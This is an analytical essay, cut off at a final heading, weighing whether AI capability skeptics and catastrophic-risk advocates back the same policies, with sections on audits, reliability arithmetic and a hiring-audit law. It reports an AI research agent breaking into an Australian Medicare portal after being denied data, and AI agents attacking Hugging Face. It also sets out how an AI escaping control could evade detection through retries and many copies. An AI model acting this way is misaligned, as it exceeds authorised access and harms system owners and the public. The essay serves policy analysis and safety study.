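# Do capability skepticism and catastrophic risk concern recommend the same AI policies?

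## What are the two worries, and what does each ask governments to do?

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) tend to give one of two reasons. Some think that AI systems fail more often than their makers admit, and that people rely on them anyway. Others think that the systems are becoming capable enough to help someone kill on a large scale, or to escape human control. Although these reasons seem opposed, both groups ask for some policies with the same names. It is far from clear that they mean the same things by them.

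One worry is overtrust, which means relying on an AI system more than its performance warrants. For example, someone with chest pain might stay at home after reading a calm, fluent answer from a chatbot. OpenAI has added a dedicated space to ChatGPT where users can share their medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a study led by physicians and computer scientists at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco. The team compared chatbots' answers on 100 clinical cases with a benchmark from a panel of 29 board-certified physicians. Depending on the model, the advice had the potential to cause severe harm between 8.9 and 24.5 percent of the time. These rates measure potential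 harm to someone who followed the advice, not actual injuries. An independent analysis also found that ChatGPT Health did not always recognize emergencies or respond reliably to people with suicidal thoughts, according to Gesund.at's *ChatGPT Health* (2026).

The other worry about the same product is that the general-purpose model underneath the chatbot could become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Knowledge of infection and toxicity can help a poisoner as well as a patient, so the better the model gets at medicine, the more it might help an attacker. A still more capable model might plan and act in pursuit of aims that nobody meant it to have. For someone with this worry, an improvement in the chatbot's accuracy is not reassuring and could even be bad news.

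### Who holds each view

Capability skepticism is the view that AI systems are less dependable or capable than claimed, so that the main danger is relying on them too much. Its best-known advocates include Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI systems at Google until 2020; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and, with some qualification, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*.

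Catastrophic risk concern is the view that AI may become capable enough to cause mass harm, through misuse or loss of human control. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, endorsed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors hold a version of this view in which AI advances quickly. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, describes how AI might develop over a few years.

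Many people don't fit neatly into either group. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, for example, worries about catastrophe from present-day AI. She argued in a Reuters story that BusinessWorld carried that AI could already sway decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and that it "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make such risks worse.

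### Three claims inside skepticism

The word "skepticism" is used for three different claims: that today's systems are unreliable, that progress will be slow, and that social effects will be gradual. A person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

Bender told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". One example is a program that the software company Epic offered hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. One of the program's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned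 to detect diagnoses that doctors had already made, which doesn't help them catch sepsis earlier.

Bender (2026) goes further and denies that "AI" is one thing. She argues that programs that fold proteins, play chess and translate are separate and purpose-built, and that lumping them together creates the illusion of something that learns flexibly. She is right about chess engines, but her point fits current chatbots badly, since a single model translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality, where each rung reduces the work a programmer must do to get a computer to perform a new task.

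The claim about slow progress has proved the least accurate. Chatham House (2023), the London policy institute, made a mild version of it, arguing that AI had always moved through unpredictable "springs" and "winters", so the next breakthroughs might come soon or be a long way off. The breakthroughs came soon afterwards.

In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and they warn readers not to take them for AI skeptics. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. They compare AI to electricity, whose productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around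 the production line and reorganize the work inside them. For AI, they point to a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In their view, society can intervene at many points because benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, rather than when a laboratory develops it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that capable AI systems will gain power. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, worry that rising capability may give AI systems power over the world, and that this power may then lead to a loss of human control. They mostly despair of keeping very capable systems away from power, so they focus on alignment, which means getting a system to act as people intend even when it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent capable systems from gaining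 power in the first place. They argue that organizations don't give a system consequential decisions until it has performed well on less critical ones, and that a system that misreads its instructions would fail long before it reached anything important.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team at AI Futures Project, argues that this picture has the wrong adopters in it, because the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions before it can install a sepsis predictor, but its doctors can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without any of these. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It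 expects the resulting models to be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. In this scenario, the adopters that matter most are governments, militaries and the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and know how to use their own products.

The doctors are a real difficulty for the claim that caution slows adoption wherever the stakes are high. They are much weaker evidence that a self-improvement loop is on its way. And they should trouble a capability skeptic at least as much as anyone else, because fast, informal adoption of an unreliable tool is what overtrust looks like in practice. (The two teams have since written a joint essay on where they agree.)

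### Skepticism for and against regulation

None of the three claims settles whether a government should act. Unreliability seems like a good reason to regulate AI, since governments regulate brakes and medicines for the same reason. Sarah Myers West directs the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI. In 2023 she complained that companies were overhyping their products and wanted "regulation and enforcement" in the present, according to AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. Hanna and Bender, writing in *Scientific American*, similarly wanted research-based policy that would keep the focus on not using the technology to hurt people. Skepticism can also point toward a different regulator. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble, not the apocalypse* warns of an economic catastrophe and advises policymakers to resist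 the industry's hype.

But doubt about a danger becomes an argument for leaving AI alone, because a rule against an imaginary danger has drawbacks and no benefits. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter in the newsletter of Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, is an example from the spring of 2023, when an open letter had just proposed a six-month pause in training the largest models. The writer called the proposal "ill-advised" and regretted that AI "doomsayers" had done a better job than the optimists of shaping the story. The writer was skeptical only about the danger and enthusiastic about the products. A capability skeptic like Bender would reject both views.

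Narayanan and Kapoor take yet another position. They favor rules on how people use AI in consequential settings, but oppose drastic restrictions on its development, partly because they think concentrating AI in few hands would make society less resilient. So "the skeptics' policy" is vague unless we specify which skeptic we mean and which of the three claims that skeptic holds.

### A halt, a license or a head start

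People who fear catastrophe disagree at least as sharply. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes the choice starkly. If someone is going to build a machine that seizes control of the world, one response is to build a harmless one first, and another is to try to stop anyone from building such machines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI since the 1990s, wants advanced AI development stopped. In *Time* magazine in 2023, he demanded that we "shut it all down". *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, is the most famous request for a halt, but it was milder and proposed a six-month pause. In September 2025 the institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a stronger statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific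 consensus that it can be done safely. The institute lists about 134,000 signatories to this statement.

Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, made the opposite bet. Its defenders, Justen reports, argue that only a company with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can do the research needed to make such models safe. They say it can also put pressure on its rivals by adopting voluntary commitments, and is well placed to warn governments if something goes wrong. Many in Yudkowsky's circle consider this hypocritical, because they think the company is helping to cause the catastrophe it warns about.

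Regulated development falls between the halt and the head start, and lets companies continue under conditions that a government sets. Licensing is the usual proposal. The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice argued for it in a joint letter in October 2023, which they presented as a response to both present harms and emerging threats. Myers West distrusted the idea when speakers proposed it at a US Senate hearing. AI Now Institute's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* quotes her fear of a "superficial checkbox exercise" that would let licensed companies carry on without "any real liability when these systems go wrong". Her objection is practical, since a license addresses the harm that a future model might do, and a company could use it as cover for the harm its present model does.

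### The pause letter and the reply

The two worries came into public conflict in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that Bengio signed it. The request was narrower than its reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market, so a medical chatbot running on GPT-4 could have gone on giving bad advice during the pause.

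The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a joint reply on March 31, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted attention on how the companies were already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power.

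The two texts are closer on policy than their tone suggests, though more so on some policies than others. The pause letter asked for independent outside experts to audit shared safety protocols, and for an "auditing and certification ecosystem". In testimony to the US Senate the following year, Mitchell pressed for rigorous evaluation of models and systems, and for due diligence by developers (Mitchell (2024), *Oversight of AI*). The requests for auditing and evaluation are similar, although evaluation falls short of an audit because a company can evaluate itself.

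The pause letter also listed "liability for AI-caused harm". The four researchers wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artefacts but with their builders", and liability law is one way to enforce that principle. The texts differ on transparency. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the reply put transparency first among the things regulators should focus on, ahead of accountability and labor practices. The pause letter uses "transparent" once, in a list of qualities that researchers should give AI systems, next to "interpretable" and "robust". Building systems whose workings engineers can follow is a scientific goal, separate from the legal goal of making companies show the public what they are doing, and achieving either would not bring about the other.

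Chomanski (2023), in *Pauses, parrots, and poor arguments*, reads the reply as accepting that a pause would be desirable but rejecting the reasons given for it. He thinks both sides gave far too little argument for their recommendations. Mitchell also pointed out that it was unclear which systems counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", a drafting problem that any such rule would face. In its answers to critics, the institute acknowledged present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, so the quarrel was largely about priority. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) finds that virtually all critics of this letter and a similar one complained that the signatories neglected the problems AI was already causing. Bender has not softened her criticism, and in May 2026 she described the companies' warnings about their own products as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated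 claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

### Five instruments

Most of these requests involve five instruments. In an audit, someone independent of the developer examines an AI system or its developer, as when a panel of outside physicians tests a medical chatbot's answers. A use limit governs where people may use an AI system or how much autonomy they may give it, for example by forbidding a chatbot to prescribe drugs. Human oversight lets a person check, correct or stop what the system does. Liability rules make companies or users pay for harm their AI systems cause. An access limit governs who may obtain a model, or whether its developer may release it.

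## Can a system be both unreliable and dangerous?

The two worries can both be right about the same system because they concern different properties. Capability is what a system can do at its best, given enough attempts and help. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does a task, and how bad its failures are. A chatbot that nobody should trust with chest pain might therefore still be able to help someone commit mass murder. Simple arithmetic shows why a system that is very capable but unreliable is dangerous.

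### One success in fifty, or ten in a row

Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task with probability p each time it tries. Researchers use the name pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

They use the similar name pass^k for the chance that every attempt succeeds:

pass^k = p^k

These formulas can give very different impressions of the same system. A system that seems dependable because it is right nine times in ten has only a 35 percent chance of being right ten times in a row. A seemingly useless system that succeeds one time in twenty has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts.

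| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 50 attempts | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | practically none |
| 1% | 39% | practically none |
| 5% | 92% | practically none |
| 50% | practically certain | 0.1% |
| 90% | practically certain | 35% |
| 99.9% | practically certain | 99% |

An attacker looking for a hole in a company's software cares about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because one way in is enough even if the other forty-nine attempts fail. A hospital cares about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because each answer concerns a different patient and a success with one doesn't make up for a failure with another.

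The table also shows that raising a system's success rate from 0.1 to 5 percent per attempt greatly improves the attacker's prospects but still leaves the hospital with a system it can't use. So a model can become dangerous long before it becomes reliable, and for much of that time the skeptic and the person who fears catastrophe may both describe it correctly.

### When the arithmetic misleads

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, that the user can recognize a success, and that failures have only minor consequences. Any of these assumptions can be false, which changes how worried we should be.

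METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has data on whether a model's failures are independent across attempts. It times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its attempts were not all coin flips, as the 50 percent figure might suggest.

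If every attempt were an independent coin flip, ten attempts would solve 99.9 percent of the tasks. In fact, GPT-5 would solve about two-thirds of them with retries, and further attempts would add little. Ten successes in a row would also be far more common than the one in a thousand expected from coin flips. So when a success rate is an average over easy and hard tasks, the formulas overstate how much an attacker gains by retrying and understate how reliable the system is on the tasks it can do. The hospital could benefit from that reliability if it knew in advance which tasks those were.

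Some attackers can recognize success more easily than others. A hacker knows at once when an attempt to break into a server has worked, but someone with fifty AI-written recipes for a poison can't tell which is right without equipment, time and some risk of arrest. Pass@k is therefore a better guide to hacking than to biological or chemical attacks. Hospitals face the same difficulty. They can't simply ask a chatbot five times and choose the best reply, because doctors can't spot the right answer at a glance.

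Failed attempts set an attacker back when someone reacts to them. A server that locks an intruder out after five attempts cuts the chance of success in the example above from 92 percent to 23 percent, without any change to the model.

The consequences of failure matter even more for the fear that an AI system will escape human control. If a plan has fifty steps, each with a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan goes unnoticed about one time in two hundred, so an unreliable system that tried it would probably get caught. But if people catch one copy of the system and leave the others running, and the copies make five hundred such attempts in total, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent. Unreliability therefore offers some protection against loss of control, but how much depends on what people do after the first failure.

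### Does reliability improve with capability?

This unreliability may be temporary if better models are also more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests that idea on AI agents, which are systems that take actions with tools such as web browsers and databases.

They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates a customer service desk where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail at random.

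They divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency means getting the same result when nothing has changed, and robustness means coping with rewordings and faults. Predictability means the agent's confidence matches its performance. Safety, in their narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does. They score consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. This lets them measure reliability separately from capability.

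Over two years, agents' accuracy rose rapidly, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded a request.

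Recent models did break far fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But confidence can be accurate on average without showing which answers to check, as when a model is right 70 percent of the time and reports 70 percent confidence in every answer. Models' ability to separate their right answers from their wrong ones generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

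The study used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and only one software setup for each. An AI model judged the safety violations, which introduces errors. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the best models of December 2026. The researchers sensibly left safety out of the overall score so that an average wouldn't hide rare disasters, but this excludes one of the areas where models improved most. The study is good evidence that reliability lags behind capability, but it doesn't show that reliability has stopped improving.

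METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, seems to contradict even this weaker claim, because it attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. I don't think the conflict is serious. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a hundred-step task 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent per step that rises to 90 percent. So a model can only complete longer tasks if it makes fewer mistakes or recovers from more of them. Rabanser and colleagues ask whether an agent that finished a task today would finish it again tomorrow, and a model can get much better at avoiding or recovering from mistakes without becoming much more consistent in this sense.

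### What AI could do by late 2026

The evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable is now much stronger. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

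Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend across models is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data and finds that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation.

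Mathematics offers the most striking results, and it is unusually similar to an attack in that one success can outweigh many failures. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. That rate would be unacceptable in a hospital, but it is a major success in mathematics, because a failed proof does little harm and a computer can often check a successful one. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025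 combined.

Models do worse where success is harder to check. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and had people grade the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. The models relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, and a model that can't recognize the better answer gains little from producing fifty answers.

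METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, models improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks within a year.

OpenAI's data on its own research show that the tasks its agents can handle shrink from hours to minutes when the required success rate rises from about 50 percent to 80 percent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) applies an 80 percent success requirement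 to OpenAI's data. Naam estimates that extrapolating METR's trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that OpenAI's data support.

Naam's ratio should be interpreted cautiously because it compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation from a different index rather than with METR's measurements. Some of the tasks employees assign may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses. But the gap is so large that these problems would have to be severe to erase it.

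### Which skeptical claims survive?

The claims that AI progress would be slow and that these systems only appear to do new intellectual work have both turned out to be wrong. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, argued that the summer's mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they looked. Even if that argument holds for the summer's results, it can't account for the proofs that followed in the autumn.

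AI systems are still unreliable, though they no longer fail at everything difficult. They fail unpredictably, they are weaker at work that nobody can check automatically, and high benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether they can work unsupervised. These weaknesses are enough to justify the worry about overtrust. Better models might make overtrust worse, because people have more reason to stop checking a system that is usually right.

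It is harder to say whether the social effects will be gradual. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is already speeding up AI research inside one company. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland and colleagues, who belong to the *AI 2027* team, forecast that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027.

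This is some evidence against slow adoption everywhere, but it comes from an AI company, where the *AI 2027* team said adoption would be fastest. Outsiders also can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", but that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The effects may still be gradual in hospitals and government offices.

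### One breach, two explanations

In the early hours of June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on a research task about medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

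OpenAI told the agency that runs Medicare's services that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

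Someone worried about overtrust would say that OpenAI relied on its product too much. The company gave an agent an ordinary research task and enough freedom to break into a government website. The agent crossed a limit that any competent human researcher would have understood. Gebru and Bender similarly argue that the summer's hacking incidents reveal poor security, and that talk of "rogue" models shifts blame from companies to their products. This explanation suggests limiting how much autonomy companies may give agents, supervising agents more closely while they run, holding companies liable when their agents break in somewhere, and securing the website.

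Someone who fears catastrophe would focus on the fact that the agent *could* break in. It found a weakness in a government server and exploited it while pursuing a goal unrelated to hacking. When it couldn't break into one target, it tried another, and retrying gives an attacker more chances to succeed. OpenAI discovered the breach when it later reviewed "billions" of evaluation and training runs. At that scale, even very rare behavior becomes likely. If each run had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a break-in, a billion independent runs would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. This explanation suggests containing powerful models during training and testing, keeping them off the live internet, and having outsiders examine them before a company uses them internally.

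The explanations are compatible, and neither set of policies makes the other pointless. The agent tried to break in because it had poor judgment, and it succeeded because it was good at hacking. But many familiar rules would not have covered the incident. A ban on releasing dangerous models would not have applied, because OpenAI had not released this one, and neither would a rule about which AI products hospitals may buy. To prevent a similar breach, a government needs rules that cover AI companies' internal work.

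Both explanations also support a duty to report incidents quickly. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company didn't notify the agency until September 10, nearly twelve weeks after the event. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). There were delays within the government too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first noticed it about 36 hours later, and news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

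## Do both worries call for the same audits?

Capability skeptics and people who fear catastrophe both want independent audits, but they want the audits to answer different questions. A skeptic wants to know whether a product does what its seller claims, for the people who will use it. Someone who fears catastrophe wants to know the worst the underlying model could do, either on its own or when used by a skilled and patient attacker. These questions need different tests, and a reassuring answer to one is very weak evidence about the other.

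### Two audits, step by step

A reliability audit starts with a claim, such as a company's statement that its AI agent can review hospital records accurately. The auditors define what counts as a correct review and which patients and hospitals the claim covers. They collect cases that resemble real ones, including messy ones. They run the agent as hospital staff would, with ordinary instructions and the usual checking. Then they count the failures, record how bad each one was, and check whether failures are more common for some groups of patients.

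Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ran a test of this kind on 16 agent systems and 750 cases. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers. The agents answered questions about past patients, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers chose a rule for which answers a clinician should check, then tested it unchanged on cases they had not used to choose it. Without checking, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But to reach 76 percent, clinicians had to check 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. A hospital that compared only accuracy scores would have missed this difference, which could decide whether the product saves staff time.

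In a dangerous-capability audit, the auditors choose a harm, such as a break-in at a power company, and pick tasks that an attacker would have to complete to cause it. They care more about the model's best performance than its performance for a typical user, so they put a lot of work into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. They may switch off the safety filters, give the model specialized tools, have experts write its instructions, and allow it hundreds of attempts. They also need to finish before release, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

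Even a test just before release may come too late. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research, an organization that tests whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

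| | Reliability audit | Dangerous-capability audit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A claim about a product | A harm that someone or something might cause |
| Test cases | Typical of real use | As close as is safe to the steps of an attack |
| How testers use the model | As customers would | As the most skilled attacker would |
| Result that matters | How often it fails, and how badly | Whether it ever succeeds, and with how much help |
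| Error to guard against | Overstating performance | Understating performance |

An auditor will overstate how reliable a product is by picking easy cases, and understate how dangerous a model is by giving up after a few clumsy attempts. Both errors suit the developer, who would like to hear that the product works and that the model is harmless. The model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test, which can spoil either kind of audit.

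### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose the auditors run a product 300 times and it never fails. It's tempting to conclude that it almost never will. But if a product fails 1 percent of the time, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean trials is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

About one in twenty products with a 1 percent failure rate would get through all 300 trials without a failure. So 300 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The true rate could be far lower, but the audit can't show this. A hospital group that used the product on 20,000 patients a year might still see 200 failures.

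Stricter standards require many more trials. Ruling out failure rates above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard, SIL 4, which requires a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000. Establishing that through testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Now suppose that auditors make 300 attempts at a dangerous task and none succeeds. By the same calculation, the model could still have a 1 percent success rate. An attacker who also gets 300 attempts would then succeed at least once with probability

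1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This is pass@k again, with k equal to 300. An audit with no successes is therefore compatible with an attacker who is very likely to succeed. However many trials the auditors run, a clean audit leaves open a 95 percent chance of at least one success for an attacker who makes the same number of attempts. To lower that figure to 5 percent, the auditors would need about 58 times as many clean attempts as the attacker has, or roughly 17,500 against an attacker with 300.

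Auditors could make 17,500 automated attempts to break into a test server, but nobody can run 17,500 laboratory experiments on making a virus. Even a large number of trials isn't enough if they are the wrong kind. Testing a medical chatbot on 3,000 easy cases doesn't show how it handles hard ones, and testing a model with thousands of badly written requests doesn't show what a skilled attacker could get out of it.

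### New York City's hiring audits

In New York City, a reliability audit has been a legal requirement for years. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has banned employers from using automated hiring tools without a bias audit from the past year, a public summary of the results, and notice to candidates, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains. (DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.)

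The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if its ratios are very low.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 of these audits, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, after a search that took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public list. An industry report found that over 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. This doesn't prove that most of them broke the law, since employers have wide latitude to decide that it doesn't cover their software.

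The audits were often poor. In 83 percent of them, auditors lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool above also assessed 100 people whose sex nobody recorded. If they were all women and it rejected them all, the women's success rate would fall to 40 in 200 and their impact ratio to 0.4. When Gerchick and colleagues made similarly pessimistic assumptions, 70 percent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others. Some auditors used invented applicants, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

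Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. It adds that the city received only two complaints in two years, and that its complaint line misdirected nine of the investigators' 12 test calls. Complaints would be a poor way to find violations even if the phone line worked, because rejected applicants can't see how a tool treated everyone else. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their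 firm, DCI Consulting, carries out many of these audits.

The law would be too narrow even if it were better enforced. A bias audit compares how a tool treats different groups, so a tool that chose applicants by lottery would usually do very well. Someone who doubts that hiring software can identify good workers would learn almost nothing from a perfect score.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

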